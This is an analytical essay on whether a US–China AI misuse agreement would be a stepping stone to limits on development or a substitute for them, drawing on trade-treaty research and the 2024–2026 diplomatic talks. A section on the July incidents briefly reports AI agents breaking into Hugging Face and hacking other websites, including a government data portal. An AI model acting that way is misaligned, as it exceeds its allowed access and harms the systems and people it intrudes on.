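In 1998 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that governments get deeper cooperation if they start with a few committed states and admit others later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their model with 11 states that vote on how much each may pollute a shared body of water. Each state prefers a different limit, but all members must follow the same one. If all 11 join and decide by simple majority, they adopt the sixth-strictest of their preferred limits. If only the five states that want the strictest limits join, they adopt the third-strictest. The founders can then admit each of the others once it is ready for the stricter rule.

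This is nearly the opposite of starting with a broad misuse agreement that almost any government could accept. It suggests that a large, shallow agreement will be hard to deepen, because its least willing members have a say in every later rule.

Gilligan shows that the result depends on making every member follow the same rule. In his own model, states can accept different limits, and one state proposes a treaty that takes effect only if every invited state agrees. His example has four fairly clean states, one of which makes the proposal, and one heavy polluter.

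| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without the heavy polluter | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three clean states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The heavy polluter cuts its pollution by only a third, but that benefits the other states enough for three of them to make much larger cuts in return. Including the least willing state therefore makes most of the others do more. The polluter would prefer to stay outside and benefit from everyone else's efforts, but it joins because the treaty would otherwise fail. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties often take effect without some of the states that matter.

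An agreement that starts with enough depth could still lose it as more countries join. The working paper *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* looks for this in the GATT and the WTO, which make most decisions by consensus. Both increased trade among their members most when they had the fewest members. Their effect on trade among members weakened as more countries joined, and eventually became too small to distinguish from chance. Growth in membership may not have caused this decline, because the countries that joined later may have traded differently and the early members had already made many of the easiest tariff cuts.

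For AI, the main difficulty with starting small is that the most willing governments may have little to limit. Countries that train no frontier models could agree to a strict cap and give up almost nothing, but this would do little to reduce the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty starts with the two leading powers instead. However, it sets the same computation thresholds for every country, so accommodating reluctant members could mean weakening the limits for everyone. Different limits for different countries might be easier to negotiate, but the country with the lower limit would have to accept falling behind.

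These models also vary an agreement's membership but not its subject. They can help in working out how to get from a weak development limit to a stronger one, but are less useful for working out how to get from rules on terrorists to rules on states.

### What tariffs reveal about the order of agreements

Trade offers better measurements because governments set separate tariffs on thousands of products. In a *preferential trade agreement*, countries lower tariffs for each other but not for outsiders. WTO negotiations aim for cuts that apply to all members. Economists have long argued over whether preferential deals are "building blocks" for these wider cuts or "stumbling blocks" to them. These terms roughly correspond to "stepping stones" and "substitutes" in the debate over AI agreements.

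Worldwide totals of trade agreements can't show whether a first agreement helps or hinders the next. *Preferential Trade Agreements* (Limão 2016) reports that four times as many preferential agreements were in force in 2010 as in 1990, and that the average WTO member had joined 13. No major worldwide negotiation had succeeded since the WTO's creation. This suggests that preferential deals replaced worldwide ones, but average tariffs on imports from ordinary WTO members fell over the same years. Governments may also have turned to preferential deals because the worldwide talks had stalled.

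Product-level data give a better idea of what would have happened without an agreement. *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (Limão, 2006) uses such data for the United States and finds that its preferential agreements hindered wider tariff cuts. Limão's companion paper, *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* (2006), examines agreements in which the United States offered better access to its market in return for help with something other than trade, such as its programme rewarding Andean countries for cooperation against drug trafficking.

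A general tariff cut makes this kind of reward less valuable. If Colombian exporters pay no tariff while their competitors pay 20%, cutting the competitors' tariff to 5% shrinks Colombia's advantage, and Washington can demand less help in return. The United States therefore has a reason to keep the general tariff high. Countries with privileged access also have a reason to oppose wider cuts, and Limão reports that their opposition nearly caused WTO talks to collapse in 2004.

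To test this, he looked at American tariffs charged as a fixed sum per unit, such as cents per kilogram. He compared the tariffs on goods that the preferential partners exported with those on similar goods they did not export, before and after the last completed round of worldwide trade talks. The agreements made the general tariffs on the partners' goods 33% higher on average than they would otherwise have been.

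This is unusually direct evidence that one agreement weakened a later one, but it measures how far tariffs fell in talks that succeeded, so it doesn't show that preferential deals made a worldwide agreement less likely. The goods with preferences may also have differed from the comparison goods in ways that made lobbyists resist cuts, although Limão tried to control for this.

Karacaovali and Limão (2008) found a similar conflict between some of the European Union's preferential agreements and its wider tariff cuts in two rounds of talks. The conflict did not arise when countries joined the Union, perhaps because the Union can reward its members in other ways, such as payments from its budget. The evidence for Europe is weaker when the comparison accounts for each tariff's initial level.

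The effect was the opposite in Latin America. In *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?* (2008), Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas studied ten countries from 1990 to 2001. When a country lowered tariffs for its preferential partners in one industry, it tended to lower that industry's tariffs for outsiders afterwards. The cuts for outsiders were larger where the partner was an important supplier. The pattern was absent in customs unions, whose members have to set a common tariff on outsiders.

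### Why the trade results differ

Tariff levels probably explain part of the difference. A preferential deal can make importers switch from an efficient supplier outside the agreement to a more expensive one inside it, because the insider pays no tariff. The government then loses revenue without its consumers gaining much. High tariffs on outsiders make this worse, so many Latin American governments had good reason to reduce them. Members of preferential agreements there that started with high tariffs cut them up to three times as aggressively as their low-tariff partners. The United States and the European Union had lower tariffs and less to gain from further cuts.

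The purpose of the agreements also differed. In the programmes that Limão studied, the United States offered tariff advantages in exchange for cooperation, and wider tariff cuts reduced how much cooperation it could get in return. Latin American governments could cut tariffs for outsiders unilaterally when this helped their economies. Preferential agreements with broader commitments beyond tariffs also seem to come with larger tariff cuts for outsiders, so what a first agreement contains may matter as much as the fact that it comes first.

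Cause and effect can also run in both directions. After the worldwide trade talks of the 1990s, the United States was most likely to give preferential trade partners immediate duty-free access for goods on which it had already made the largest general tariff cuts. One round of cuts may have made the next easier, or those industries may have been too weak to resist either round.

For AI, the American case suggests looking at what each government receives for signing a misuse agreement. Suppose Washington offered China better access to advanced chips in return for stricter controls on dangerous open-weight models. A cap on training would make those chips less valuable, so China would gain less from the bargain and Washington would lose some of its influence. Both would have a new reason to oppose the cap. If Washington offered lower tariffs on ordinary goods, the cap would not reduce the value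 of the reward. Limão similarly proposes paying trade partners through import subsidies, whose value does not depend on keeping general tariffs high.

The Latin American case also has a parallel in AI, though a weaker one. If American and Chinese companies blocked dangerous requests, attackers might move to models from other countries, just as importers switch suppliers after a preferential trade deal. The two governments would have a reason to extend their rules to more countries. But this would spread misuse rules without requiring either government to limit its own training.

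### Public support for a stronger policy

Governments also respond to voters, who may be less willing to support a costly policy once they know of a cheaper one. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested this in six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also support enrolling households in a green energy plan by default, with the option to leave.

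The researchers think that the energy plan gave people false hope that society could solve the problem at little cost. Telling participants how little the plan would achieve, and making the tax seem less expensive, removed the effect. Support for the energy plan did not fall, so people did not need to reject it to support the tax.

Substitution could be weaker or stronger in AI talks than in this experiment. The energy plan and the carbon tax both reduce emissions, whereas a misuse agreement would reduce support for loss-of-control limits only among people who confused the two problems or thought governments had done enough about AI. Such confusion may be common, though. Participants in an experiment also respond within minutes, while a treaty stays in the news for months and opponents can point out what it leaves undone.

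Reviews of research on *spillover*, in which one policy or environmentally friendly act affects support for another, have found small or mixed effects. These findings don't justify assuming that every mild measure weakens support for stronger ones. The carbon-tax experiments better support the narrower claim that a mild measure can do so when people overestimate its effect.

The studies also suggest that leaders should tell the public plainly that a misuse agreement does not address loss of control. A clause in the treaty may not be enough, as with the partial test ban.

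A direct test for AI would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read only about a proposed development limit. The second would first learn that governments had signed a misuse agreement, and the third would also learn that the agreement did not cover loss of control. Lower support for the limit in the second group than in the first would indicate that people treat the agreement as a substitute. If support recovered in the third group, that would show that clearly explaining what the agreement leaves out helps. Researchers would need to repeat the questions some months later and ideally include officials, whose views matter more in negotiations than the average voter's.

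### How far the results apply to two governments

The ratings below are judgements about whether the causes at work in each study would also operate between Washington and Beijing, not about the quality of the research. The tariff studies, for example, measure effects most precisely, but they concern a policy that governments can adjust one product at a time.

| Result | Transfer to AI talks | Main reason |
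|---|---|---|
| High compliance may only reflect easy promises (Downs and colleagues) | High | Both governments would choose which AI promises to make |
| Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement (Downs and colleagues) | Moderate | Cheating is tempting in both cases, but a secretly trained model could bring a lead that later punishment would not remove |
| Starting with willing states gives deeper cooperation (the 1998 model) | Low | The countries that matter most are among the least willing |
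| Broad membership need not reduce depth (Gilligan) | Low at first, higher later | Talks would start with two countries, but others would eventually have to join |
| Preferential deals hindered wider tariff cuts (Limão) | Moderate if a limit would devalue the reward for signing, otherwise low | The effect comes from protecting an existing advantage |
| Preferential deals encouraged wider tariff cuts (Estevadeordal and colleagues) | Low | Lower tariffs could benefit a country acting alone, but a training limit could cost it the lead |
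| A mild measure reduced support for a carbon tax (Hagmann and colleagues) | Moderate for voters, low for negotiators | Voters may overestimate a misuse agreement, but negotiators know what it leaves out |

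## What the US–China AI talks have covered and agreed since 2024

The US–China talks on AI are more direct evidence of how the two governments would behave than studies of tariffs and carbon taxes. That evidence is still incomplete, because the governments have discussed misuse but have not signed an agreement on it. The table lists the main official meetings and statements up to early December 2026.

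| Date and occasion | Topics discussed | Commitments made | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | AI risks, misuse, American technology restrictions | None | None |
| November 2024, Lima | AI and nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | None |
| May 2026, Beijing summit | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors, by the American account | Start a government dialogue on AI | None |
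| July 2026, Shanghai AI conference | Abuse of AI by terrorists and criminals | None between the two governments, only a nonbinding call from the chair | None |
| 20–23 September 2026, talks before the Washington summit | Non-state actors, uncontrollable agents, a channel for incidents | Groundwork for the summit | None |
| 25–26 September 2026, results of the Washington summit | Risks and benefits of AI | Hold a further dialogue in November and create an incident channel | None |
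| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Military AI, security risks, human control | Humans take part in major military action, by the American account | None |
| 27 November 2026, planned dialogue session | No published agenda | No published result by early December | None known |

Neither government has publicly asked the other for a limit, so the last column would probably be the same if they had never met. The subjects of the talks have changed more, and the reasons are relevant to both the stepping-stone view and the substitution view.

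### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. Misuse by terrorists and criminals was later an easier subject than this accusation against China, because neither government had to defend them.

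In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The aisafetychina article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with this agreement. That is doubtful because Jake Sullivan described more than a year of negotiations, which would have begun before the Geneva meeting. The meeting may still have helped.

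The statement also added little to US commitments, since Washington had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's promise to do the same was new. The promise restricts how the two governments use AI in that one military decision, but it does not limit which AI systems they can train.

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for more than two years. The obvious reasons are Donald Trump's return to office and a trade conflict, which would probably have interrupted the talks whatever subject they had started with. But the gap also shows how little a leaders' statement does to keep officials talking. The Lima statement created no office or schedule of meetings that could have survived the change of government.

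Some Chinese experts wanted to resume the talks. aisafetychina reports that in January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences used an appearance at Davos to call for new official talks. A month later in Munich, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Both spoke before the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named non-state actors as the subject for new talks, so Chinese interest in a dialogue did not depend on that choice.

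### From the Beijing summit to the September talks

During Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Bessent ranked the dialogue among the visit's three most important achievements and said it would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors.

Only the American side gave that description. According to aisafetychina, the Chinese announcement gave no details of the talks' scope. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". His remark could apply to nearly any safety problem, including systems that their own developers can't control.

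In July the chair of the Shanghai AI conference called for joint action against terrorists and criminals who abuse AI. China hosted the conference, and a chair's statement doesn't need other governments to sign it. The statement shows that Beijing was willing to publicly support action on the subject Bessent had chosen, but it created no new obligations between the two governments.

Bessent had expected the dialogue to start four to eight weeks after the Beijing summit, but it took about 18 weeks. On 30 July he and the American trade representative spoke by video with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covers trade and the consensus reached in Beijing but does not mention AI.

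The same officials finally took up AI during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. By then Bessent had added AI agents that nobody could control to his list of dangers. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI and placed it within the two countries' trade consultations, so the Geneva talks apparently belonged to an earlier series.

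Handling AI through the trade consultations gets it senior attention without a new bureaucracy, because Bessent and He talk regularly and can reach their presidents quickly. It also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the officials responsible for AI will also be fighting over tariffs.

Trade talks have moved faster than the AI talks. At the May summit the presidents also agreed to create a trade council, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* reports that the two governments had already agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI talks have produced no comparable figure. Some difference was likely, because tariffs are easier to count and exporters lobby for lower ones. Still, the two governments can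 agree on specific commitments within six months when both want them.

### An incident channel that nobody has defined

The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same results from the Chinese side the next day. The governments would hold another dialogue in November and set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Some commentators compared the channel to the 1963 US–Soviet hotline.

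Neither announcement specified when to use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant its use or what each government would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and "who sits at each end".

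Whether the channel addresses loss of control at all will depend on the definition. The table applies two possible definitions, neither from an official text, to a few cases.

| Event | Duty to report only harm to the other country | Duty to report any serious loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agents break into another company in the same country | No | Yes |
| The agents get into the other country's power grid | Yes | Yes |
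| Criminals direct an AI model to attack a hospital in the other country | Yes | No |
| Thieves copy an unreleased model | Only if they use it against the other country | No |
| A company trains a much more capable model without an accident | No | No |

The first definition would make the channel a tool for avoiding misunderstandings. Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has this use in mind when he writes that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack if American agents entered sensitive Chinese systems. The second would make governments tell each other about failures at home, which is much closer to what a development limit would need but also much more embarrassing. Under either definition, governments would not have to tell each other when they were successfully training a dangerous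 model.

Some people in China want the wider duty. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary suggests these might start with how to define a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. Negotiators would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that fails to report.

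These proposals are more demanding than most of the American suggestions for the talks. A penalty for failing to report would be unusual even in nuclear agreements between rivals. But the commentary does not present the list as China's formal position, and the government can later drop ideas floated through an affiliated account. The commentary also calls for more countries to be involved in AI governance, which could make it harder to agree on a strict reporting duty.

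### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. The first rule covers every such decision, even sorting drone images, while the second applies only to major operations, without defining "major".

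The Chinese account is vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but named no restriction on military systems. Neither government has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in the Czech article. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also found no explanation of how the understanding would work.

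Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the missing details matter because, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The human would then only press a button. He added that China's armed forces have pursued AI because it speeds up their decisions, and that a careful human check would slow those decisions somewhat.

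The understanding may have changed even less on the American side. Since 2012 a Defense Department directive has required designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Meanwhile, the armed forces are expanding their use of AI. On 30 September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Two Senate bills that would protect human accountability in such systems have not passed.

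The Shenzhen understanding covers more military decisions than the Lima statement but commits the governments less firmly, because both governments published the Lima promise, while the promise about military operations comes from one American official's television interview. If the governments put that promise in writing at a later meeting, it would extend a rule on nuclear weapons to ordinary warfare and be the clearest sign so far of one promise leading to a broader one. It would still restrict the use of AI, not its development.

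### Momentum or the accidents of July

Between May and September, the United States widened its agenda from misuse by non-state actors to include uncontrollable AI agents. People who see misuse agreements as a first step toward loss-of-control limits could argue that the easier subject opened the way to the harder one. The other explanation is that something frightening happened in those months and prompted the change.

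The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. After that summer, officials who listed only non-state actors would have left out the year's most prominent AI incidents.

Momentum is a poor explanation for the timing. The stepping-stone mechanisms require some experience of cooperation, such as officials who have worked together or promises that both sides have kept. By September, four months after deciding to talk, the governments had not held a single session on misuse, so they had no experience from these talks to build on.

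Even if nobody had mentioned AI in Beijing, officials could have discussed uncontrollable agents after the July incidents, either at the regular trade consultations Bessent and He were already holding or during Xi's planned visit to Washington. Perhaps the May decision saved them a few weeks of arguing about whether AI belonged on the agenda.

The July incidents don't explain everything either, because Xiao Qian had proposed communication channels for AI incidents two months before the break-in. That same week in May, her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents among the subjects for cooperation, as did Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. None of the three speaks for the Chinese government, but officials in Beijing hear from all of them. The Chinese account of the July call doesn't mention AI, which also suggests that nobody rushed to change the agenda, though a short statement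 about trade might have left AI out anyway.

So the wider agenda may mainly reflect a change in Washington's position. Beijing had never adopted Bessent's narrow description, and Chinese experts had been raising the broader dangers all along. The July incidents then gave the Americans a reason to raise them too. This explanation fits the dates better than momentum does, but it rests on public remarks. American briefing papers from June that already proposed talks on loss of control would be strong evidence against it.

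Bessent's own reason, given on 10 November, was that as the technology advances, so will "the need to engage in new areas of risk management" (The Straits Times). On this account, the agenda grows because AI becomes more dangerous, and would do so whether or not the first talks succeeded. In a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments go further than the exchange of testing practices Bessent expects and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither idea covers models that a company uses only internally.

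### Has anyone used the talks as an excuse?

No American or Chinese official appears to have cited the talks as a reason not to limit development. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, but he cited American leadership in AI as the reason. Bessent rejected a pause two weeks before the dialogue was announced, so the dialogue can't have been the cause.

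Trump sounded slightly more open to regulation after Shenzhen. According to Frudd, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the same summit he had declared his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI, so the friendlier remark is weak evidence that he changed his mind. But if he were using the talks as a substitute for loss-of-control limits, he would be expected to say the opposite, that the guardrails already in place were enough.

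Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". This argument should worry people who want limits, because it treats the danger of misuse as a reason to train more capable models. He could make the argument without any talks. An agreement that reduced attacks would weaken it, but talks that publicised misuse without preventing it would not.

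He also described the race for better AI and the safeguards as "two very different" things. That lets him support human control of weapons while opposing anything that slows American companies. Officials who negotiate on those terms will find it natural to leave limits out, even if none of them uses the dialogue as an excuse.

Kyle Chan offers another reason to doubt that the talks are holding limits back. He thinks Trump feels free to approve the talks because he is confident that the United States leads in AI. If Chan is right, a proposal to cap training would make Trump less comfortable with the talks, because it would threaten that lead. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

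### China's condition and the chip restrictions

According to China's state broadcaster, China's condition for the talks is that Washington separate security threats from technological competition and accept rules that bind American companies equally. Beijing fears that the United States will label Chinese models dangerous because they perform well.

Others have raised the same concern. aisafetychina quotes Cai Cuihong's warning that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should cooperate on AI and stop treating technology excessively as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). A China Daily editorial published the day before, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*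 (2026), accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

Three days after Wang spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, including the ones on chips rented abroad. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the best China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while trying to build their own chips.

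The restrictions slow AI development in China, but they are not a development limit that would prevent loss of control. The United States imposed them to keep its lead, they do not restrict American training, and China never agreed to them. They may also make a real limit harder to reach, because Chinese negotiators will have good reason to ask how an American proposal to cap computing power differs from the rules of 16 November.

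Xi met Trump three days later anyway. Beijing will evidently talk before Washington lifts its chip restrictions, but it may still require their removal before making significant concessions. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry called the rules on remote computing an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports. The ministry, which had announced the AI dialogue in September, also protested against American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

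Bessent and Beijing both say they want to keep safety separate from competition, but they mean nearly opposite things. Bessent means that safety talks need not affect the race or the chip restrictions, while Beijing means that Washington must stop using safety to justify restrictions that help it win the race.

Rules against terrorists could satisfy both governments, provided they left open-weight models alone. A limit on development could not satisfy both, because it would apply to the chips and models over which the two countries compete. If it bound American companies just as tightly, it might meet the Chinese demand for equal treatment, but it would take away the freedom Bessent wants to protect for the United States. The condition therefore makes a misuse agreement easier to imagine than a development limit, for reasons that predate the talks.

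### The next meetings

The governments had promised a separate dialogue session for November, which Caixin still described as due five days after the Shenzhen summit. UDN, a Taiwanese news group, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the session would take place on 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the trade consultations. Neither government seems to have published a result in the days after that date. The session may have been postponed, or the governments may have met without making any public statement.

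Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The trade truce expires less than four weeks later and may well take up most of their time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying in Shenzhen that the governments might prefer to start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips and could build trust. In this version of the stepping-stone argument, AI is one of the harder subjects left for later.

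Less than seven months have passed since the Beijing summit, too little time to tell a slow success from a failure. Seven months after governments signed them, neither the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer nor the partial test ban had led to any new limits. An observer at that point could not have known that governments would take decades longer to strengthen the test ban than the ozone rules.

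The United States and China also have no misuse agreement yet whose effects anyone could measure. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a duty to keep AI models from terrorists. For now, the most informative text they could publish would be a definition of an AI incident. If it covers accidents inside a company involving a model the company has not released, the two governments will have accepted a duty that rules against terrorist use would not require.
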